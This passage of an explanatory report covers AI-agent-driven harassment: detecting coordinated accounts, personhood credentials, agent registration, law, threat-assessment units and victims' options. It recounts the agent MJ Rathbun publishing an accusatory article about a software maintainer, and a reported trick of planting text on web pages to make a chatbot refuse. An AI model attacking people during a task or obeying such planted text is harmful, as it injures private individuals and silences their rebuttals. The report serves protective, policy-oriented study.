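The detector that compared meaning did much better, and it found campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. However, its scores against the quietest campaigns overstate how well it worked. On average, no more than one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign, because some genuine channels resembled each other even more closely. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the fake channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the genuine ones. With ten fake channels and 195 genuine ones, that would be 8 correct alarms and about 32 false ones.

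The errors also fell unevenly. In that case the detector wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that compared words had a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that the channels most at risk were those that repeated the same agencies or echoed each other. A support group whose members share each other's posts could have the same problem.

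A campaign against one person should be easier to detect in one respect, because a platform could compare only the posts that name the target. Accusations against the surgeon nearly always include her name, whereas the quietest campaigns in the experiment spread vague rumours without distinctive names. But nobody has measured how much narrowing the comparison would help, and genuine patients would use her name too.

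Some real operations are still much cruder than these. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which published 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026, an average of roughly 670 each. A platform that found such accounts only after hundreds of posts would do very little to help a stalking victim.

The number of coordinated accounts also depends heavily on what researchers count as coordination. *Attentional DoS* (2026) counted between 6,360 and 12,861 such accounts on X when it looked for activity within minutes, but 84,804 when it looked for repeated reposting. A platform's claim to have removed thousands of coordinated accounts therefore means little unless the platform explains how it defines coordination.

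Other signs don't depend on what a single post contains:

- **Opening dates.** *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) describes a method that looks for days on which unusually many accounts were opened. It should catch someone who opens twenty in an afternoon, but not someone who opened them over two years or bought old ones.
- **Sudden changes.** *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts now vary their timing and language to pass as genuine communities, and treats changes in an account's behaviour as a possible giveaway. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes software that follows a user's writing style for signs that someone has sold or automated the account. An honest user who starts drafting posts with a chatbot would probably set it off too.
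- **Personal details.** Lermen and colleagues also tested whether language models could match accounts that belong to the same person. When they required 99% of the matches to be right, they could link 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% by an older method. For people who posted in different Reddit forums about films, the figure was only 2.8%.

The last method poses a serious risk to victims, because software that links a stalker's accounts can also link a victim's old account to the one she opened after she moved away. It may also work less well against an AI agent, which can give each account an invented life. A less intrusive option is for platforms to compare the devices, internet connections and recovery telephone numbers that accounts use. Platforms usually have this information already, and can compare it internally without telling anybody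 who the user is.

### One operator or a genuine crowd

Many new accounts making similar claims about one person are a sign of a harassment campaign. A platform would also see this pattern if five patients injured by the same surgeon found each other and opened anonymous accounts to warn others.

A crowd can also be hostile without anybody organising it. Angry gamblers sent 42% of the verified abuse in the 2025 tennis figures that Hiru News reports. When a favourite loses, hundreds of people who don't know each other may send her much the same insult within an hour, with no ringleader for a platform to find.

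An account's history is better evidence of whether it is genuine than its wording. A genuine patient has usually posted about other things, sometimes for years, and her interest in the surgeon begins around a particular date. Real witnesses also tend to disagree about details, and they hear of an accusation through people they know. Five accounts run by one person are more likely to have no earlier posts and no connections except to each other. An operator can fake most of this, but has to start preparing the accounts long before the campaign, perhaps a year ahead.

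A shared device is stronger evidence that one person runs several accounts than a shared internet connection is. Nurses who complain about the same surgeon from the hospital's network may look like one person, and so may women who live in the same refuge. An operator who routes each account through a different connection will look like several people.

Checking accusations against evidence from outside the platform works better than relying on any of these signs. An independent reviewer could ask each accuser privately for the date of the operation and, with their consent, confirm it with the hospital. The hospital would have no record of patients whom an agent had invented. This takes hours for each case, and for many true accusations there is no record to check.

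Some campaigns start with one person and then attract genuine supporters. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran their campaigns in a simulation where a language model wrote every channel's posts. When ordinary channels could see the campaign, between 10 and 15 of them repeated its claims in their own words. In the tests with reworded posts, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had been persuaded by the campaign. Simulated channels may be easier to persuade than people, but several readers sided with Rathbun after reading only its version. A platform would have been wrong to treat those readers as fake accounts, even though they were repeating an agent's accusation.

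The simulation also suggests that detection will get harder. No detector worked well in it. One model had written all the posts in its ordinary channels, which made them about 40 times as similar in meaning as the real channels. If the five injured patients each ask a chatbot to tidy up their complaint, the complaints may resemble each other more than a careful forger's would.

A platform's response should therefore depend on how sure it can be that one operator is behind a cluster. Suppose, with invented proportions, that 300 of every 1,000 suspicious clusters are the work of one operator and 700 are genuine crowds. A detector with the error rates from the quietest campaign would catch 240 of the fake clusters and wrongly flag 116 genuine ones. If the platform deleted everything flagged, about a third of the deletions would silence real people. For loud campaigns, Antonakaki and Ioannidis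 found that at most 0.3% of genuine channels were wrongly flagged, which would mean at most about two of the 700 genuine clusters.

Deleting the posts may be justified when the evidence is that good. Otherwise, a platform can slow them down, stop recommending them, and ask a person to review them. It can also tell the target what it has noticed, which would help someone who doesn't know whether the posts come from one person or forty.

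### Proving that an account belongs to one person

Platforms could try to prevent sockpuppets instead of detecting them. Under a system called proof of personhood, an organisation checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, for example by examining a passport or scanning an iris, and then issues them a digital credential. In the more private designs, cryptography lets a platform confirm that the credential is valid and that nobody has already used it there, without learning whose it is.

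Such a credential would make five invented witnesses much harder to produce, though it would not stop an agent from posting, since a stalker could open an account himself and let the agent run it. Platforms could also use it to block the person instead of the account. This would help stalking victims more than a better detector would, because someone the target has blocked could not return the next day under another name.

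James Florence used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms to harass women. If proof of personhood had limited him to one account per platform, he would have had about half as many accounts and could still have harassed women on every site. Stalkers could also buy or borrow credentials, as fraudsters already buy identities. There is little evidence yet on whether proof of personhood reduces harassment.

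The rule would also catch many people who have good reasons for a second account. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) notes that not all sockpuppets are malicious. A teacher may want to keep her private life from her pupils, and a dissident may need an account that nobody can connect to his name. If a platform stores copies of passports, a hacker or a government can obtain them. Private credentials reduce this risk, but the dissident still has to trust that the system works as described. Some people also have no passport.

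An optional system would avoid the worst of these problems. Refuge lists a filter for messages from unverified users among the measures in Ofcom's guidance. A target could switch it on during a harassment campaign without stopping unverified accounts from operating elsewhere. She could decide for herself whether to accept missing some messages from people who need to stay anonymous.

### Identifying agents and their operators

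In his account of the matplotlib case, Shambaugh calls for rules that require AI agents to be identified, make operators liable for them and oblige platforms to enforce both. He argues that people behave well partly because they have a reputation to lose, whereas operators can edit, copy or abandon an agent.

An identifier could work like a car's number plate. The public would see that an account belongs to an agent, and the platform or a registry would hold the operator's name and release it only under a legal order. Rathbun's website already identified it as an agent, which made Shambaugh less afraid, but he still had nobody to ask to switch it off. A platform could also bar an operator from running other agents there if one of them attacks a private person.

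Operators can prove that they control an agent without giving their names. When Shambaugh asked Rathbun's operator to come forward, he asked anyone claiming the role to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which only someone with access to those accounts could do. A registry could use a similar test to confirm that a registrant controls an agent, though it would still need a real name to hold anyone responsible.

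The scheme's obvious weakness is that a determined harasser won't register. He can run an agent from an ordinary account, and Shambaugh acknowledges that the big developers can't control open models on people's own computers. Registration would probably work best on people like Rathbun's operator, who seems to have been careless rather than vindictive. It would also give platforms a simpler rule to enforce, because they could remove an unregistered agent without deciding whether its accusations were true.

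### Search results and AI answers

An accusation on an obscure blog does most of its damage when somebody searches for the target's name. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, people can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in results for their name. The page stays online, and other searches can still find it. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that a search engine must grant the request if the person provides evidence that the page is manifestly inaccurate, even if they have not sued its publisher.

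Each of these requests covers only one web address, so an agent can get around them by publishing the same story at another. The target must also prove that something didn't happen, which is easier with a forged court document than with a claim that she was rude to a patient.

Search engines could instead demote accusations against private people when they come from new sites with no record of reliable publishing. Demotion is milder than removal because a reader with the link can still open the page, and a mistake is easy to reverse. But this rule could also demote a former patient's first blog post about a dangerous doctor. It might be fairer to demote such pages only when there are signs that one person is behind several of them.

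People in the United States have no general right to have a page removed from search results, and federal law largely protects search engines from lawsuits over what others publish. It is less clear that this protection covers an answer that a company's own AI writes.

AI answers need separate treatment because a reader may never see the pages behind them. Thomas Germain got his invented hot-dog championship into AI answers with a single page. A product could require that an accusation against a private person be supported by sources that don't all trace back to the same place. Without that support, it could name the source and its date, or decline to repeat the claim. Declining would sometimes protect a guilty person, for instance when a family asks about a carer whose only accuser is telling the truth.

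Strangers may also be able to stop a chatbot from answering. Shambaugh asked several chatbots about his own case and found that their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two of his readers suggested that this happened with Anthropic's Claude because people had filled the agent's pages on GitHub with a piece of text that makes the model refuse. If they were right, a harasser could use the same trick to stop a chatbot from reading a victim's rebuttal.

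### What the law requires

**United Kingdom.** The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms and search services to protect users from illegal content, including harassment and stalking. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But the measures best suited to a campaign by many accounts, such as rate limits and bulk blocking, come from guidance that goes beyond companies' legal duties. The charity Refuge wants the government to make that guidance enforceable. Ofcom plans to report in summer 2027 on what companies have done.

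Enforcement has gone further on intimate images. In September 2026, Ofcom opened a programme to check whether services use hash-matching, which turns a known image into a digital fingerprint and blocks copies of it. By late November it had opened two investigations and was consulting on a rule that would require services to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report. It expected to publish its final decision by mid-2027. Because hash-matching works on copies, it would do little against someone who generates a new fake picture every day.

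The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to explain their decisions to users whose posts they remove. Platforms must also suspend the handling of reports from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones, which helps against false mass reporting. An operator with forty accounts could evade this rule unless the platform links the accounts. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including gender-based violence and the use of fake or automated accounts.

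The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. One reason was that X let anyone buy its blue verification tick without meaningfully checking who they were. Filtering out unverified accounts would therefore have done little to protect a stalking victim.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person in it complains. The duty covers deepfakes and copies, according to advice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Hays Post (2026) reprinted. Newsroom America reports that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that victims can report a platform that misses the deadline.

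The Act would have helped the women whose faces Florence put on sexual images, but it does not apply to an article like Rathbun's or to 12 false reviews of a surgeon, because they contain no intimate images.

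## What police, courts and clinics can do

Even if a platform deletes every message a fixated man sends, he will still be fixated. He may open another account, or stop sending messages and go to the target's house. Police and psychiatrists who specialise in such cases therefore concentrate on the man: whether he is ill, whether he owns a gun, what he has lost and who still talks to him. They developed these methods before AI agents existed, and most of the methods depend on knowing who he is.

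### How the London unit works

The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre in London, which opened in 2006, is a police unit that includes National Health Service staff. James, Farnham and Wilson (2014) report in *The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre*, an insider account, that the unit then had nine police officers and four forensic nurses, supervised by three psychiatrists and a psychologist, and received about 1,000 referrals a year.

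British politicians and royalty receive tens of thousands of bizarre messages a year, so the unit gives the people who open the post a checklist and asks them to refer only the worrying messages. A detective and a nurse then search police databases, old correspondence and the internet, and rate the case as low, moderate or high concern the same day. They seek health records only if the rating is moderate or high.

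More than half of referrals are of low concern, and the unit normally leaves those people alone because its staff have found that intervening can make matters worse. For the others, the unit persuades local services to act. It may arrange a psychiatric assessment, for example, or ask police to remove a gun. Its nurses and doctors can see medical records but usually give the police only their conclusions. The information police pass to doctors is often more useful, because a psychiatrist may not know that a calm outpatient writes threats between appointments.

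The unit doesn't try to identify future attackers. Barry-Walsh, James and Mullen (2020) call that a "hopeless task" in *Fixated Threat Assessment Centers*. James and colleagues compare the unit's approach to preventing heart attacks, where doctors treat everyone with high blood pressure without knowing who would otherwise have had one.

### One case, from e-mail to discharge

James and colleagues illustrate the work with an anonymised case. A 53-year-old man e-mailed his MP, copying in the prime minister, to say that "someone will have to die" if the MP did not resolve his situation. He gave his name and address. Within two hours the unit had found out that he had a conviction for assaulting a neighbour, had complained for years about a mobile phone mast in his road, had recently unsettled the MP's staff, and held a shotgun licence. The case workers rated him high concern, and local police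 took the gun that afternoon.

His family doctor told the unit's psychiatrist that the man had been in a psychiatric hospital five years earlier with a possible psychotic illness. He blamed the mast for his daughter's cancer and believed that the MP was conspiring with the phone company. He had lost his job, and three months earlier his wife had left and taken their daughter.

Members of the unit visited him the next morning. He was polite, said he had no plans to hurt anybody, and agreed to stay in touch. A local social worker did not see why the unit was concerned. But the unit had also found his web page, which argued that citizens could use violence against a criminal government, and it asked local psychiatrists to assess him urgently. The psychiatrists planned to see him the following day. That night he threw a stone through the MP's window, terrifying the MP's wife and young children.

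Police arrested him, and he went from court to a psychiatric hospital. A month later the hospital needed the bed and discharged him without planning his aftercare. He stopped his medication, and within about a week he was back at the MP's house. His second stay lasted about four months. This time the plan included medication, psychological therapy, compulsory treatment after discharge, and a social worker who got some of his debts written off. He sent the MP nothing in the first three months after discharge. By six months he had part-time work and was seeing his daughter regularly.

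Blocking the man's e-mails would not have helped the MP, and it would have deprived the unit of its warning. The e-mail was not a crime, because it did not directly threaten a particular person. The prime minister's office had already sent a standard reply to letters he wrote two years earlier, then discarded them.

When he said he had been a special forces soldier, a police officer and a solicitor, the unit took the claims for probable delusions, but all three were true. Assessors will probably find such judgements harder when a patient, or somebody who wants to discredit him, can produce convincing false documents. The unit's own staff chose the case as an illustration, so it can't show how often the method works.

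### Whether the units reduce harassment

In an early study of 100 cases of moderate or high concern, 86 people had a psychotic illness. After the unit intervened, hospitals admitted 57 of the 100 and community mental health teams took on 26. The unit lowered its rating to low concern in 80 cases, although it was judging its own work. By 2014 the share of people it sent to hospital had fallen to about 35%, because it had worked through a backlog of untreated cases.

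A better study counted incidents in police and health records for 100 consecutive cases. James and colleagues report these changes:

| Incidents | One year after, compared with one year before | Two years after, compared with two years before |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted communications | 42% fewer | 47% fewer |
| Approaches | 77% fewer | 68% fewer |

The published version, *Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment* (2016), adds that police call-outs and stops fell. Most results were similar whether or not a hospital had detained the person, so detention alone probably doesn't explain them.

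However, the study had no separate comparison group, and people come to the unit's attention when their behaviour is at its worst. Suppose somebody approaches a palace at random, $\lambda$ times a year on average, and one of these approaches leads to a referral. If that approach counts towards the "before" total, the expected number is $1+\lambda T$ in the $T$ years before the referral and $\lambda T$ in the $T$ years after it. Even if the unit does nothing, approaches will seem to fall by

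$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda T}$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the apparent fall is 77% over one year and 63% over two, which is close to what the study found. The model is crude, since many people reach the unit because of a letter, but it shows that a large fall in approaches is weaker evidence than it looks. The same effect explains the fall in communications less well, because it should shrink over a longer period and the measured fall grew slightly. Some people would also have stopped by themselves.

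The figures from other countries cover who is referred, but not what happens to them afterwards. *Public Figure Fixation* (Pathé, Lowry and colleagues, 2016) examined 400 consecutive referrals to a Queensland unit and found a high proportion of delusional disorders. These disorders are easy to miss because the person may seem well on every subject except the delusion. *Liberty or life* (Barry-Walsh, 2025) reports that New Zealand's unit has dealt with over 700 referrals and that half of the people had a psychotic illness. Many have no settled home. The unit sometimes can't find a person it believes is seriously ill, or lacks the evidence that the law requires for compulsory treatment.

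### Why most victims can't use these units

Most stalking victims are private people, but these units serve public figures. The London unit advises police forces on other difficult cases but does not take them over. *Stalking risks to celebrities and public figures* (2018) points out that even celebrities usually have to rely on local police.

Extending the units to everybody would also be less effective than their results suggest. Psychosis was only about half as common in Mullen's 1999 clinic sample as in the London cases, and hospitals can seldom detain people without a serious mental illness. *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* notes that few stalkers seek help voluntarily and only a minority qualify for compulsory treatment. Courts therefore have to apply most of the pressure to stop, and the review recommends a mental health assessment for everyone convicted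 of stalking.

### Protective orders and what victims try

A protective order typically forbids a stalker to contact or approach the victim, and police can arrest one who does. In an American national survey from the mid-1990s, 69% of the women and 81% of the men who had obtained an order said that the stalker had violated it. In 2002, the researcher Brian Spitzberg combined many studies and found an average violation rate of 40%. In about a fifth of cases, victims felt that things had got worse after the order.

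These rates don't show whether orders reduce stalking. A man who phoned his former wife every night before the order and phones her once after it has violated it, but she is much better off. To find out whether orders help, researchers need to compare victims who obtained one with similar victims who didn't.

Acevedo (2006), in *An Exploration of Victim-Initiated Interventions and the Duration of Stalking*, came closest to this. She analysed how long stalking lasted for 146 women in Pennsylvania whose stalkers were former partners, then repeated the analysis on 337 women from the national survey. In the table, a number above 1 means stalking tended to end sooner for women who reported the step, and a number below 1 means it tended to last longer.

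| Step | Pennsylvania | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted the police | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| Police arrested the stalker | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Restraining order | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Changed telephone number | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Moved house | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Threatened to tell the police, his parents or his employer | 1.77 | No equivalent question |

No police or court measure had a statistically significant link with how long stalking lasted in either sample. This is only weak evidence that the measures fail, because the samples were too small for precise estimates. The margin of error on the Pennsylvania figure for restraining orders runs from about 0.7 to 2.3, so an order could have cut the monthly chance that stalking would end by 30%, or more than doubled it. That figure also includes women who asked for an order and were refused.

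In Pennsylvania, changing a telephone number was significantly linked to longer stalking. But neither survey recorded when most of the steps were taken, and a woman whose stalker has called for five years has had more time to change her number than one whose stalker stopped after a month. The long stalking probably led to the change of number rather than resulting from it. Threatening to report the stalker was linked to shorter stalking. This could not be checked in the national survey, where the closest question was whether the victim had followed or harassed the stalker. Acevedo cautions that some stalkers may respond to a threat with violence.

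A court order can be useful even if the stalker disobeys it. *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* treats a breach as a sign that every type of risk has risen, so police learn something about the risk he poses that they could not have learned from his letters.

### Multi-agency work and treatment

For private victims, the closest equivalent to the London unit is the UK's Multi-Agency Stalking Intervention Programme, which ran pilots in three police areas. In Cheshire, police, health workers, victim advocates and others shared information about both the stalker and the victim and agreed on a plan. Belur (2024) reports results only for Cheshire, because the other two areas had trouble recording and sharing data.

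Of 71 stalkers whom the Cheshire unit had monitored for at least six months, 30 (42.3%) had continued stalking. Among those treated directly by the unit's health staff, the figure was 17.6%. The treatment may have helped, or the people who accepted it may have been readier to change. A statistical analysis found no significant effect of any intervention, though with 71 cases it could easily have missed one. Cheshire police brought charges in 17.7% of stalking cases, compared with 14.6% in a similar force, but were more likely to charge the less serious offence.

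In trials of psychological treatment, too, an encouraging early result became less clear in a better study. In *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for the Treatment of Stalking Offenders*, Rosenfeld, Galietta and colleagues (2007) gave 29 stalkers a six-month course of a therapy that teaches people to manage strong emotions and impulses. None of the 14 who finished stalked again, compared with four of the 15 who dropped out (26.7%). If those four had been spread at random among the 29, all of them would have been drop-outs about 6% of the time. People who finish therapy also tend to be more motivated and better organised than people who leave, which could explain some of the difference.

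The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 109 people, which Palo Alto University's *Adapting DBT for Stalking Offenders* summarises. Half received the same therapy and half received anger management. The two groups reoffended at similar rates over a year, and people who completed treatment did no better than those who didn't. The difference in the first study therefore probably came from chance or from who stayed in treatment.

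Both groups reoffended less than untreated stalkers in earlier American studies, so both treatments may have worked. But the trial had no untreated group, and the earlier studies involved different people. Both groups also had closely supervised therapists who kept reassessing risk, and this attention may have mattered more than the type of therapy. The trial supports offering well-supervised treatment, but not paying extra for this particular type.

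### Orders, chat logs and treatment when AI is involved

An order that forbids indirect contact may already cover messages from an AI agent, but explicit wording would avoid a dispute in court. A judge could forbid a stalker from using software to contact, track or impersonate the victim, give him a day to switch off any agent that does so, and require him to list the accounts it uses. In England and Wales, police can apply for a stalking protection order themselves. The order can impose requirements as well as prohibitions, and breaching it can lead to up to five years in prison.

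If a court order didn't require the stalker to switch off his agent, a breach would be hard to interpret. When an insult arrives two days after the hearing, the stalker may be defying the court, or his agent may be following last month's instructions. If the order does require it, he is at fault either way, and the agent's records should show which happened. Courts can also direct orders at the company, as when a California judge made OpenAI keep an account blocked. Because the Constitution protects free speech, American courts are more reluctant to forbid someone to write *about* another person than to write *to* her, so orders are less likely to cover campaigns that consist of public accusations.

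Chat logs could help prosecutors prove what a stalker intended. A man may say he only wanted an apology, but he would struggle to explain away an instruction telling an AI agent to make his former manager afraid to come to work. A log could equally show that an operator had told the agent to leave her alone. Companies don't keep logs forever, but police in the United States can require a company to preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the demand, while they obtain a warrant for the contents.

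Police could also pass relevant extracts from the chatbot conversations to the stalker's doctors, as the London unit does with threatening letters, so that treatment could address his use of the chatbot. A care plan might aim to put him back in touch with a sister or a friend who will question his theories, and a therapist might read some of the conversations with him and ask what he never told the chatbot. A court could ban him from using AI to write about the victim. A ban on all AI would be much harder to enforce because AI is now built into search engines and phones. These suggestions extend what clinicians already do, but none is supported by a trial.

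### Nothing starts until somebody identifies the operator

The phone-mast case moved quickly because the man signed his e-mail. If an anonymous AI agent had sent the same words, the unit would not have known whom to check for a gun, whose doctor to call or whose door to knock on. It could still have warned the MP and asked police to check the security of his home, because neither step requires a suspect.

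To find an operator, police usually have to start with the account that posted the messages, ask the platform for its connection records, and then ask an internet or hosting company who was using that connection. Each company may require a separate legal order, and some will be abroad. Police may be able to identify the operator faster through payment records for a model or a rented server. But those records may be spread across several AI companies if the operator used more than one, as MJ Rathbun's did, and there may be none for an open-weight model run at home.

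In the United States, a victim can also sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to identify him. Judges generally require some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and the victim has to pay a lawyer in the meantime. A police investigation costs the victim nothing, but a local force with hundreds of stalking reports may decide that one defamatory blog doesn't justify weeks of work.

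More AI-written mail would strain the specialist units too. The London unit's 13 police officers and nurses could not visit ten times as many people, so it would depend even more on the checklists in politicians' offices. Those checklists cover a writer's behaviour, emotional state and declarations, and software can imitate the last two.

### An operator who did not order the attack

If police find the operator and he says, as Rathbun's did, that he never asked for an attack, a stalking conviction would be difficult. The US federal statute requires an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them for one of those purposes, and a course of conduct rather than a single act. An operator who wanted better code for a charting library had no such intent, and Rathbun published only one sustained attack.

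Prosecutors may have an easier task if an agent makes threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about a man who sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the defendant was aware others could take his words as threats of violence and sent them anyway. An operator who never read his agent's messages can hardly have known how they would sound. But if the agent had threatened somebody the week before and he left it running, a jury might well find him reckless about the next threat.

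The law of England and Wales is stricter on this point, because a person is guilty of harassment if they pursue a course of conduct that they know, or ought to know, amounts to harassment. An operator who had received a dozen complaints would struggle to plead ignorance. A court would still have to accept that the agent's posts were the operator's conduct, and the government's plan for a new stalking offence does not obviously settle that question.

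A target who sues for **negligence** has to show that the operator owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. She doesn't have to prove that he meant any harm. Giving an agent a blog, telling it not to stand down and then ignoring it looks careless. The operator could reply that nobody would have expected a coding assistant to denounce a volunteer, though each widely reported case weakens this defense. American courts also often refuse compensation for distress alone, which is the main injury in many of these campaigns.

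An operator will probably not avoid liability by blaming the AI system. Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of her case. Similarly, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 held Air Canada responsible for bad advice that its website's chatbot gave a passenger, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot itself was responsible.

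**Defamation** law fits Rathbun's article better than stalking law does, because one publication is enough. The target, a volunteer, would have to point to false statements of fact, such as a claim that he did something he didn't do. Calling him insecure is probably an opinion. In the United States, a private person usually has to show that the publisher was at least negligent about the truth, while a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. An operator who hadn't read the article would have a strong defense against a public figure but a weak one against a private person. Much of the case might therefore be about whether the maintainer of a popular software library is a public figure.

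In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed the statement, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Neither fact would help an operator whose agent posts an accusation on a public blog where employers can find it.

Telling the operator what the agent is doing may strengthen all of these claims. Once he has a clear written complaint with links, he can no longer say he didn't know, and anything the agent publishes afterwards is much easier to blame on him. A court order has the same effect, but a stronger one.

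### What victims can do

Research hasn't shown that moving house, changing a telephone number, confronting the stalker or calling the police early makes stalking end sooner. Confronting him could also be dangerous. In Acevedo's study, women who called the police at once fared neither better nor worse than the rest. Reporting is still worthwhile because police can check for weapons and previous victims, apply for orders and demand records that a victim can't obtain.

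A threat from a former partner deserves an urgent call for help even if a chatbot obviously wrote it, because former partners are the group most likely to be violent. The same is true if there are signs that the harasser has been near the victim's home, has learned something private that isn't online, or has broken a court order.

Victims should keep the original messages, with their dates and any web addresses, before they block or report an account. A friend can do this for a victim who doesn't want to read them. The London unit couldn't use the phone-mast man's early letters because somebody had thrown them away, and a platform may delete an agent's posts before police ask for them. A victim who knows which chatbot or agent the stalker uses should tell the police early, so that they can ask the company to preserve the logs.
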